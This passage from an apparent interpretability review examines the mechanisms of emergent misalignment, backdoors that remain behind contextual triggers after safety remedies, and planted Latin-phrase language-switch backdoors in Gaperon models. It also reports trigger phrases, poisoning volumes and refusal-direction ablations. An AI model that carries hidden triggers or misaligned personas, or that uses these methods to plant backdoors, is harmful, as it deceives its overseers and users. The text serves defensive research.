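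*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on different narrow harmful tasks changes the weights in similar directions, with high cosine similarity between the updates. It also reports that interpolating between the weights of two of these fine-tuned models gives models that are still harmful.

If two harmful models used incompatible mechanisms, blending them might destroy both, so the result is some evidence that the mechanisms are compatible. It doesn't show that the models share one mechanism, because Lubana and colleagues infer different mechanisms when no low-loss path connects two models, but don't infer a shared mechanism when one does.

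Nadaf got a weaker result by adding together the adapters from four harmful domains without further training. The combined adapter raised the log-probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did alone, and about as much as the benign mixture did. This doesn't directly conflict with the interpolation finding, because summing updates is a different operation from interpolating between models.

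### Misalignment behind contextual triggers

Dubiński and colleagues found several cases in which training removed a model's misalignment on ordinary questions but not in other contexts. If all the misalignment came from one mechanism, it should have disappeared everywhere. Besides the recipe experiment, they tested three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmful training data with benign data, training on benign data afterward, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable. They asked each model the usual questions, such as how to make money quickly, then asked them again with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

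| Remedy | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% benign chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% benign chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Say in the training prompts that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

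In the last row, the cue was a remark that the user was preparing a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers when given the same remark, so the cue alone doesn't produce misalignment. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers in the teaching experiment.

Inoculation prompting, another version of the third remedy, adds a fixed instruction to every harmful example so that the model learns the behavior as a response to that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on data that trains GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a prompt includes an unusual formatting request. During training, they instructed the model to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the training suppressed the Hitler persona when they later left the instruction out.

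But with the instruction back in place, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. Some models did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Such instructions seem to trigger the behavior partly through their wording, regardless of what they tell the model to do.

Something similar happens in more realistic training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training based on human feedback to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

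These results count against a single mechanism. The training removes misalignment on ordinary questions but not misalignment after a cue, so the misalignment that remains depends on something the training didn't change. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data has two effects, a general shift in behavior and a set of tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly reduce the general shift.

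Another reading is that the model has one misaligned persona and several gates that lead to it. Benign training would close the gate for ordinary questions and leave the gate for code open, so the behaviors would share a producing stage but have separate detecting stages. The answers fit this reading because, after a cue about code, the models not only write insecure code but also give harmful advice and endorse extreme views, as ordinary misaligned models do. Dubiński and colleagues describe the result as the same broad misalignment behind a "contextual gate".

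*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that representations of character learned in fine-tuning may connect backdoors to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Nadaf points out that the evidence for this connection is correlational.

The experiment with 10,000 benign chats favors the idea of a shared part more than its headline suggests. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code gave 25.0% misaligned answers with the Python cue. If the model in this experiment started near that rate, ordinary chats also removed nearly all of its misalignment after a cue. But the benign chats were the treatment, so the experiment has no separate benign run to show how much of the drop was forgetting.

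Cross-intervention could help decide between the two readings. A researcher could extract a misalignment direction from a model that misbehaves on ordinary questions and ablate it in a model that misbehaves only after a cue. If the misalignment disappeared, with the usual controls, that would support the gate reading. If it persisted, but ablating a direction extracted from the second model removed it, separate mechanisms would be more likely.

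### Response length and weak internal signatures

Some results from training may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf studied, on financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. They trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The misalignment from the first phase largely disappeared within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky training didn't bring it back, so the model seemed to have become immune.

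But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky training made the realigned model misaligned again. They conclude that the rapid realignment was also largely an artifact, though they describe the model's loss of immunity to risky training most clearly.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. An earlier study had found that the direction of the adapter's weights turned sharply around the time misalignment appeared. They saw one such turn about 200 steps into the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the direction fluctuated both when the model was becoming more aligned and when it was becoming less aligned.

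Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated themselves, not in the data behind earlier findings. Nadaf adds that Rao and colleagues report their cosines without a chance level for comparison. Both points are fair. Rao and colleagues don't deny that emergent misalignment exists.

Their study challenges claims about how easily training removes misalignment more than it challenges Nadaf's projection result, which compares runs on the same data. It also implies that the benign copy in the training test should learn from answers as long as those used to train against A. If the corrections after "Velmora" were twice as long as the benign answers, B could weaken because the model had learned to write longer replies, which leave more room for objections.

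### Repair and location

A developer who discovers A will often try to train it away. The training test does this and measures the effect on B, so it predicts the effect of a repair more directly than the other tests do. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* proposes a defense in which developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping that this will also remove an attacker's unknown backdoors. The test's result applies only to the data and training method used, so a different repair of A might affect B differently.

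Interventions on a finished model can be poor predictors of what happens during training. Removing Nadaf's subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented all broad misalignment, but removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers. The subspace may be one of several routes to misalignment in the finished model, or removing it after training may be a weaker intervention.

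The training test can also reveal unwanted side effects. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a naturally acquired behavior close to behavior B: following a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" in a multiple-choice question. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four methods that reward giving the same answer with and without the hint. Every method reduced the influence of wrong hints, but it reduced the influence of correct hints about as much. A developer would not want this nearly complete transfer.

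The same study shows why the training test reveals little about where the shared part lies. Training on one kind of hint reduced the influence of five other kinds much less than that of the trained kind. Every hint in training came before the question, and even the trained kind kept much of its influence in a new position. Gupta and colleagues then tested hints of similar strength in different places. In Llama, one method removed 82% of the harmful influence of hints before the answer options, but only 17% for hints after them. Anyone who used transfer to measure shared machinery might conclude that the model handles these hints by separate mechanisms.

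Different kinds of hints largely used the same attention heads. Earlier work had identified a small circuit through which hints affect the answer. After training, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of the circuit's heads with those from the same prompt without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, most of which came from kinds of hints not used in training. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the signal without removing the circuit. Lubana and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers can keep relying on a misleading cue after fine-tuning on data without it.

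Strong transfer doesn't show where the overlap is either. Gradient descent can change weights throughout the network, so B might weaken because A's training altered a shared detector, a shared output stage or an early layer that both signals pass through. The weights that produce a behavior also need not be aligned with the activations that carry it. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the persona subspace, instead of removing the subspace from the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block.

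To narrow down where training acted, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For two of the four methods, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. The researcher could do the same after training against A, and check whether copying the block that weakens A also weakens B. This would locate the change that suppresses A, which may be in different layers from the mechanism that produces A.

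## A planted trigger and its natural counterpart under several measures

Researchers seldom apply several of these tests to the same two behaviors, but they have done so with the Gaperon language models. The models' developers planted a switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase, and three later studies used different tools to trace that switch inside the network. Its natural counterpart is continuing in the language of the context, as when a model reads a French passage and writes more French. Both behaviors end in the same kind of text, so researchers have to test how much of the earlier computation is also similar.

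### How the triggers entered the models

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The later studies call the smallest model 1B. For each trigger, they added 25,600 texts to the training data and trained each model on each text once. A typical text starts in English, breaks off mid-sentence for the trigger, and continues in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" or in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

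On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2%, 98.9% and 99.3% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. The German trigger worked almost as often, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%, although the models were trained on far less German. French made up 24% to 39% of the training text, depending on the phase, while Antoun and colleagues put German at less than 1%.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

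In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for each behavior. They took 1,000 English passages newer than the models' training data, split each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

To find the trigger heads, they compared English openings followed by the real trigger with the same openings followed by a fake one. They used ten fake Latin triggers per language, each matching the real trigger's token count word by word. To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and compared openings in the target language with openings in English. In both cases, the text to predict was the continuation in the target language.

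They then patched one head at a time. For the trigger, they averaged a head's activation over all prompts with the real trigger, which removes whatever depends on a particular passage. They copied this average into a run with a fake trigger and measured how much the log-probability of the continuation's first token rose. They ranked the heads by this rise and kept the top ten for each behavior.

In the 8B model, the French trigger and natural French shared five of their ten heads (a Jaccard index of 0.33), and the German trigger and natural German shared six (0.43). Across the three models, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Random lists would have an index below 0.01.

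The study also makes more useful comparisons than those with random lists. In the 8B model, pairs of natural languages shared up to eight of their ten heads. The two triggers shared five, as many as the French trigger shared with natural French. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, used many of the same heads as French and German, so planting the triggers probably didn't create these heads. However, the French trigger's heads also overlapped with those for natural German, and Lasnier and colleagues did not test an unrelated behavior, so some of the shared heads might matter for almost any continuation.

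They also checked whether a shared head does the same thing after the trigger as in ordinary text of the same language. For the top shared head in each model, they computed the cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases. Five of the six values were between 0.37 and 0.80, while the cosines between French and German outputs were closer to zero. This difference makes it unlikely that the head produces similar output on every prompt.

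The sixth value, for French in the 1B model, was 0.13. A head in that model has 64 output dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.125, positive or negative, so 0.13 is no evidence of similarity. The higher values describe only one head per model, which the researchers chose because it ranked high on both lists.

Finally, they ablated the shared heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads. For German, both with and without the trigger, ablating the shared heads raised perplexity on the continuation by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than ablating random heads, depending on the model. For French, the 1B model showed a noticeable effect, but the 8B and 24B models did not, either on the triggered switch or on ordinary French.

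Lasnier and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, which contained so much French that it became the models' default mode, with redundant pathways that take over when the shared heads are missing. This is plausible, but they did not identify the pathways. Until someone does, the French result shows that the shared heads carry relevant information, but not that either behavior depends on them. The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger for German, because ablating the same heads damages both behaviors.

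### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model on 100 prompts, comparing the scores of typical French and English tokens at the last position. When they patched that position one layer at a time, recovery of the language switch rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, counting from 0.

No single head in these early layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues ranked highest in this model are mostly in its upper third. Their overlap is therefore better evidence of how the model produces French than of how it detects the trigger.

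The early heads seem to assemble each Latin word and then add up the words, mostly ignoring their order. Four of the five other word orders triggered French at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries did far more damage, cutting the share of prompts that favored French tokens from 98% to 12%. Ordinary French text requires no such assembly, because almost every word in it identifies the language. The two behaviors therefore probably differ at the detection stage, although none of the three studies measured the overlap there separately.

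For the carrying stage, Kulumba and colleagues used the linear classifiers that label triggered activations as English. They trained one classifier per layer on 30 sentences in both languages. The classifiers labeled ordinary French correctly at every layer. After the trigger, the English label was clearest in layers 17 to 26, and the classifiers labeled the activations as French with high confidence only at the last layer.

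Yet the trigger's signal was present at every layer, since corrupting the activation at the last trigger token in any single layer removed the switch to French. In a check at three layers, corruption with ordinary English words instead of noise removed about 95% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the one that represents natural French.

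Their own measurements make the word "orthogonal" doubtful. To find the direction of natural French, they subtracted the activation for each English sentence from the activation for its French version. In layers 16 to 29, these differences point in inconsistent directions, so natural French has no stable direction there for the trigger's signal to be orthogonal to.

Another limitation is that the probes were trained to distinguish French text from English text, and a triggered prompt is in English apart from three Latin words. A probe that outputs "English" may be classifying the prompt correctly, even if another part of the activation represents the language the model is about to write. A fairer natural comparison would use English prompts that call for French output, such as translation requests. If probes trained on those prompts also failed to detect the trigger, the case for separate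 carrying stages would be much stronger.

At the producing stage, the MLP in the last layer accounted for about 62% of the trigger's effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed the next most, about 22%, but its share varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not explain its role. The probes support the researchers' claim that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and natural French alike, since they detect French in both kinds of text by the end of the network. But the patching experiments used only triggered and scrambled prompts, so they don't show how much natural French depends on the same MLP.

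Three heads in layers 27 and 30 stand out for both the French trigger and natural French in the 8B model, but the last MLP and layer 17 account for all but about 16% of the effect. This figure is rough because effects measured one component at a time don't add up exactly. A head can rank first among heads and still contribute little to the behavior. This may be another reason why ablating the shared heads hardly affected French, besides the redundant pathways that Lasnier and colleagues propose. The German trigger might work differently, but Kulumba and colleagues got only noisy results for it.

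### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to divide the trigger's signal into smaller parts. They first ranked SAE features by F1 score, a measure of how well each feature detects the trigger. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, with recall, the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. A perfect detector scores 1. The comparison texts were translation requests and samples of ordinary training data.

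They then tested up to ten of the best detectors for control. They counted an ablation only if the trigger still worked at least half the time when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations. They steered one feature at a time on prompts without a trigger. The table gives the best results from layer 15 of the 8B model, for SAEs trained on text with extra examples of the triggers.

| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Target language after steering, without trigger | Drop in target language after ablation |
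|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All six rows look the same when judged by detection alone. Only the residual-stream features control the switch, and for German they can only suppress it.

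The path that Kulumba and colleagues traced helps explain the difference. By layer 15, the trigger's signal has been in the residual stream at the last position for several layers. An attention head or MLP in layer 15 can read this signal and add output that reflects it, so a feature of that output can detect the trigger very well. But deleting the feature removes only what was added, not the original signal. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features only in layers 15 and 26. Features of the attention output in layers 3 to 7, where the signal is still forming, might have more control.

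The near-perfect F1 scores also don't establish that the features recognize the exact trigger. The comparison texts did not include fake triggers, so a feature that responds to any unfamiliar Latin phrase after English text could score almost as well. Including the fake triggers that Lasnier and colleagues built would have distinguished the two kinds of feature.

Each entry in the table is the best result from several SAEs, and the successful steering result comes from only one of them. In that SAE, ablation lowered the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and one feature steered 89% of prompts into French. In an SAE from the same layer with four times as many features, ablation lowered the rate by 61 points, but steering worked on only 4% of prompts. The reconstructions from two other SAEs did not preserve the trigger's effect, so the researchers could not use them to test ablation.

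In the same SAE, feature 11807 is the best detector of both triggers, which may explain why German steering fails. A feature that responds equally to both does not specify a language, so it could be necessary for the switch to German without being able to cause it. Antoun and colleagues suggest instead that the models were trained on too little German for one direction to induce it. But when they trained SAEs on text without triggers, one feature in layer 15 steered 93% of prompts into German. A single direction can evidently make the 8B model write German, which makes their explanation less convincing.

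### Comparing the features with natural French and German

The search for detectors cannot show how many features the triggers share with natural language. Antoun and colleagues lowered a feature's score for activity on translation requests and ordinary text, and the ordinary text contained a lot of French. A feature that responds to the French trigger and to natural French would therefore score low, however important it was to both.

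The SAEs trained without triggers provide some indirect evidence. Besides the German feature, they included one that steered 91% of prompts into French, so features learned from ordinary text can control the output language. But when the researchers replaced the activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, only 16% of prompts with the French trigger still led to French, and none with the German trigger led to German.

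This could mean that the trigger's signal is separate from the model's usual representation of the output language at layer 15, or that the reconstruction was too crude. Two of the SAEs trained with extra triggers also lost the trigger's effect, so a lack of trigger examples in training is not the only possible cause.

The evidence of shared representation is clearer in the last layer. The feature that best detects the French trigger in that layer has 95% recall but only 19% precision, so it is active on nearly all triggered prompts but also on many other texts. It mostly promotes common French words, and Antoun and colleagues interpret it as a trace of the model's decision to write French. Gradient-based attribution ranked it among the 20 most important features on 92% of the triggered prompts, yet steering with it induced almost no French, and ablating it together with two similar features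 did not reduce French at all. The feature seems to represent something common to both behaviors but not to control the planted one.

Antoun and colleagues also compared the two triggers with each other. They trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at almost every layer and counted features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. The 8B model had such features in 13 of 27 layers, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37, and the 1B model had none in ten layers. The two triggers did share three trigger heads in the 1B model, and the number rose to five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model.

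### The results by stage

The table below puts the results side by side, with the two triggers as a second pair for comparison.

| Stage | Measure | Trigger and natural language | French and German triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Patching by layer | No direct comparison | Both signals form at the last trigger token in the early layers of the 8B model |
| Carrying | Language probes | Different in layers 17 to 26, for French | No comparison |
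| Carrying | SAE features | No direct comparison, because the selection excludes shared features | Partly shared in the 8B model, separate in the 1B model |
| Producing | Top ten attention heads | 3 to 6 shared | 3 to 6 shared |
| Producing | Cosine of the top shared head's output | 0.37 to 0.80, except 0.13 for French in the 1B model | Closer to 0 |
| Producing | Ablation of the shared heads | Damages both for German, but neither for French in the larger models | No comparison |
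| Producing | SAE features in the last layer | One is active for both in French, but does not control the switch | No comparison |

The planted switch and its natural counterpart share some late attention heads, and in most cases the top shared head produces similar output for both. For German, both behaviors also depend on the shared heads. For French, the shared parts are easier to observe than to confirm by intervention, because ablating either the heads or the last-layer features had little effect in the 8B model.

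The carrying stages look separate, but the evidence comes mainly from probes that may have detected the language of the prompt. Any overlap at the detecting stage is likely to be small, because the trigger requires the model to recognize particular words and natural French does not. The claim in Lasnier and colleagues' title that triggers "hijack" language circuits best fits the late heads for German, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole path from the Latin words to the output.

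### How far the case generalizes

All three studies come from one research group at Inria in Paris, and several of its members also built the models. Other researchers also use causal methods to study backdoors. For example, Yu, Zhou and colleagues propose a causal framework in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* for analyzing backdoors that attackers plant through fine-tuning data. A trigger added to a finished model through fine-tuning could use a different mechanism from one that the model learns along with French and German.

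The results also come from one model family. Antoun and colleagues tried to extend their work to Apertus, another family with a planted German trigger. That trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. Their SAEs for the 24B Gaperon model did not train reliably either. Kulumba and colleagues studied only the 8B model.

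The choice of behavior may matter most. Gaperon's developers wanted it to write French, so the planted trigger only had to activate an ability that ordinary training was already building. A model is unlikely to learn a second way of producing French just for the trigger, so a shared producing stage was likely from the start. Continuing in the language of the context is also a normal, useful skill, unlike the unwanted natural behaviors that auditors look for.

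A harmful backdoor might activate behavior that safety training normally suppresses. Its trigger would then also have to overcome that suppression, which could require parts of the network that language switching doesn't use. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing circuits in the same way or need their own, and they call this the key question for interpretability-based defenses.

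## Why the measures disagree and how to read each pattern

In the 8B Gaperon model, the French trigger and natural French share attention heads that neither behavior clearly depends on. Measurements can conflict like this and still both be correct. Small calculations show how two behaviors can have similar directions but separate causes, or unrelated directions but a common cause.

### A shared component that does nothing

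Suppose the directions for behaviors A and B are

v_A = 3u + a and v_B = 3u + b,

where u, a and b have length one and are at right angles to one another. The dot product is 9 and each vector has a squared length of 10, so the cosine is 0.9. Now suppose that later layers ignore u, that a alone produces A, and that b alone produces B. Removing a stops A and leaves B untouched. The CKA of 0.992 in the earlier example was misleading for the same reason, because a large shared component hid the small parts that mattered.

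In practice, the researcher doesn't know a and would ablate the whole of v_A. On a prompt that triggers B, this turns 3u + b into

0.3u − 0.9a + b.

The ablation leaves the b component in place but also adds −0.9a to the activation, even though B never used a. If a and b both feed the same agreement output, −0.9a cancels most of b's contribution to it, and B nearly disappears. An idle component can therefore produce a high transfer score as well as a high cosine.

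To check for this, she can subtract the direction of a behavior with the same marker but a different output, such as answering in capital letters after "Velmora". If u is about as large in both directions, the subtraction removes most of u. Ablating what remains should then not affect B if B doesn't use a.

Real networks also contain information that they don't seem to use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that a probe for whether a model's answer is correct transfers to other models with 66% accuracy, and that removing the corresponding subspace changed only 1.5% of predictions. This is weak evidence because always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9% accuracy, so the probe may have found little to remove.

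*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares several ways of extracting a direction from Llama-3.1-70B. The direction that best distinguished tool-use steps from reasoning steps was not the one that best controlled whether the model called a tool.

SAE features can mislead in the same way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studies a toy network whose true features are known, and points out that an SAE feature's direction can match a true feature even if the SAE feature never activates when the true one is present. It proposes checking ablation specificity, which is the effect that deleting an SAE feature has on its matched true feature, divided by the effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the damage isn't specific to the matched feature.

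### Different directions that meet later

The opposite case begins with a cosine of 0. Suppose A writes a vector p to the residual stream and B writes q, where p and q have length one and are at right angles. A unit in the next layer adds the two components together and writes three times the result along a new direction, m. The residual stream keeps what was already there, so after that layer the directions are

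v_A = 3m + p and v_B = 3m + q.

The cosine is now 0.9. These vectors have the same form as 3u + a and 3u + b, but if only the shared part, m, affects the output, removing m stops both behaviors. The angle between the vectors can't distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to intervene on the shared part.

The most striking example is *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024), mentioned in the section on cosine similarity. Jacob G-W started with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in code when added at layer 8. He then trained new vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, forcing each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code.

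A reader of the post later steered the model with these vectors on a new prompt and compared the activations at layer 16. The activations were nearly collinear, while random vectors at layer 8 produced much less similar ones. This is consistent with the vectors' effects converging downstream, but training partly guarantees that result by rewarding vectors that match at layer 16. The test on a new prompt shows only that the match extends beyond the training text.

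As another reader suggested, each vector may contain a component of one true code direction, d, but that component must be very small relative to the vector's length. For orthogonal vectors, the squared cosines with d can't add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors with equal cosines can each have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The orthogonal vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, so each could have a component of up to about 0.7 along d.

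If 0.7 is enough to make the model write code, some random vectors of length 20 should also make it write code. In the model's 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of 0.035 is 1.6 standard deviations above zero, so about one random vector in 18 would reach it. Testing a few hundred random vectors would check this prediction.

An average of 20 code vectors produced a refusal, and it produced code only after Jacob G-W scaled it back up. If only the component along d mattered, the unscaled average should have produced code too, because averaging preserves that component. This result counts against the simplest version of the one-direction explanation. The vectors are also unusually long, so they might work by disturbing the model in a way ordinary prompts never do.

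The two explanations are similar. In the example, the later unit reads along the direction halfway between p and q, which one could call the true direction. The explanations differ over whether a single linear readout at layer 8 is enough to explain the effect, or whether the layers in between combine the signals in a more complicated way.

Ordinary steering vectors can also differ and still have nearly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports adding random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in two models. With ten random vectors per trait, the average change in effect was at most 0.16 standard deviations.

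### Similar steering but different ablation

Adding and removing refusal directions can give different answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, most cosines between these directions were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were near 0. Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, up from 50%.

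Steering this strong makes the model refuse almost everything, which could hide differences between the directions. The result also had an exception in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the direction from incomplete questions left the refusal rate for harmful prompts at 50%.

Ablation gave a different picture. Joad and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing after they removed one of the 11 directions, or a direction built from a mixture of all the sets:

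| Model | Range for the 11 directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

A simple calculation could explain this. Suppose each direction is an equal mixture of a shared part, s, and an individual part, which gives pairwise cosines of 0.5. Increasing the steering strength can add as much of s as needed. Ablation has no adjustable strength, and removing one direction from an activation that contains s leaves half of s. Averaging the 11 directions cancels most of their individual parts, so removing the average leaves only 8% of s.

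Joad and colleagues also found a core of SAE features that recur across kinds of refusal, and others specific to a topic or style. Their steered models differed mainly in how they refused. For example, steering with directions derived from requests that assume the model has a body made it emphasize that it isn't human. A researcher who records only whether a behavior occurs can miss such differences.

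The shared part may also need more than one dimension. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction can control refusals from safety training, and that several distinct directions do this about equally well. For refusals in other contexts, even five-dimensional subspaces did not give reliable control.

### Backup components

Ablation can make a shared component look unimportant if another component takes over. Suppose a shared head contributes 1 unit of agreement to both A and B, and a later head normally contributes nothing but adds 0.8 when the shared head is missing. Ablating the shared head then lowers agreement by only 0.2. If the later head compensates only on A's prompts, the same ablation lowers A by 0.2 and B by 1, which looks like a difference in mechanism.

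*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would therefore still break without Suzy's throw, even though her throw is what broke it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact.

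They applied the same idea to the name task in GPT-2 Small, where some attention heads copy the correct name to the output and others serve as backups. Patching each group by itself gave the backups a larger effect (0.74) than the primary heads (0.14). When they also held later components at their normal values, the primary heads had the larger effect (1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups). Because researchers rarely know in advance where the backups are, the method averages over many choices of which components to hold fixed.

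Holding backups fixed shows what a component contributes in normal operation, while letting them respond shows what would happen if a developer removed the component. The researcher should run both, partly because fixing later components doesn't always help find circuits. Doing so gave worse circuits in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it made circuits more specific to their task, but removing those circuits did less damage.

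Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose two scores for a circuit. Kill is the performance a task loses when they patch the circuit, divided by the loss from patching every candidate component. Net subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on this task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

Suppose patching a set of heads gives a kill of 0.9 on behavior A and 0.8 on behavior B. The net score for A is only 0.1, even though the heads are necessary for both behaviors. But if the kill on an unrelated behavior is also 0.8, the heads may matter for everything, not just A and B.

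The method used to find the heads can create this kind of overlap. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from a version of EAP-IG had high kill scores on four of five tasks but negative net scores on three. Their most important heads overlapped across tasks with an average Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.12 when the researchers found heads by patching them one at a time.

### Different stages, layers and part sizes

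Two tests can also disagree because one measured the producing stage and the other the carrying stage, or because one counted MLP blocks and the other counted neurons.

Taking two directions from different layers can be enough to make their cosine very low. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares each steering direction with its own versions at other layers, in four models. The size of the cosine fell from about 0.5 at a distance of two layers to nearly the random level at eight. A researcher who took A's direction from layer 14 and B's from layer 22 could therefore get a cosine near 0 even if A and B had identical directions at each layer.

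Some directions are more stable across layers. In that study, a direction for a risk-taking persona kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers. For Gemma-3 12B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between vectors for three kinds of hint, even though the vectors came from layers between 12 and 41. We can therefore still learn something from a high cosine across layers, but little from a low one.

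Averaging each behavior's direction over many layers and then comparing the averages can cause the same problem, because it mixes largely unrelated vectors. Computing the cosine within each layer and reporting the values by layer avoids this mixing.

### A push that is too strong

Steering can also produce a behavior through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose activations along A's direction normally range from 0 to 1, and agreement rises by 0.1 times the size of a push along this direction. But a later unit fires when the activation exceeds 1.5, and it raises agreement by 4 times the excess. Starting from 0, a push of 1 raises agreement by 0.1, while a push of 2 raises it by 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2. The researcher would see strong transfer with the larger push, but almost all of it would come from a unit that ordinary prompts never activate.

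*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but becomes active and affects behavior under an intervention. The dormant unit from the section on cross-intervention is one example. A planted backdoor is another, because it normally stays inactive on prompts without its trigger. A strong push along A's direction on B's prompts might therefore simply switch on A.

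In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out how often interventions use such pathways. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen could switch them off and see which interventions stopped working.

One method uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's answer when swapped between two prompts. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on a planted pathway when that pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range. On a grammar task, where the natural signal was stronger, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 Small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

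Checking whether the changed activation looks normal did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, successful interventions that used a planted pathway produced activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did. Liu and Chen got better results by testing the later layers. They forced each neuron there back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the pathway gave individual neurons unusual values, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

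Models without planted pathways gave more reassuring results. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including pushes of up to five times the average difference between two groups of prompts, depended on neurons outside their normal range. But the test would have missed nearly all cases that involved unusual combinations of neuron activity, and the tasks required only a choice between two words.

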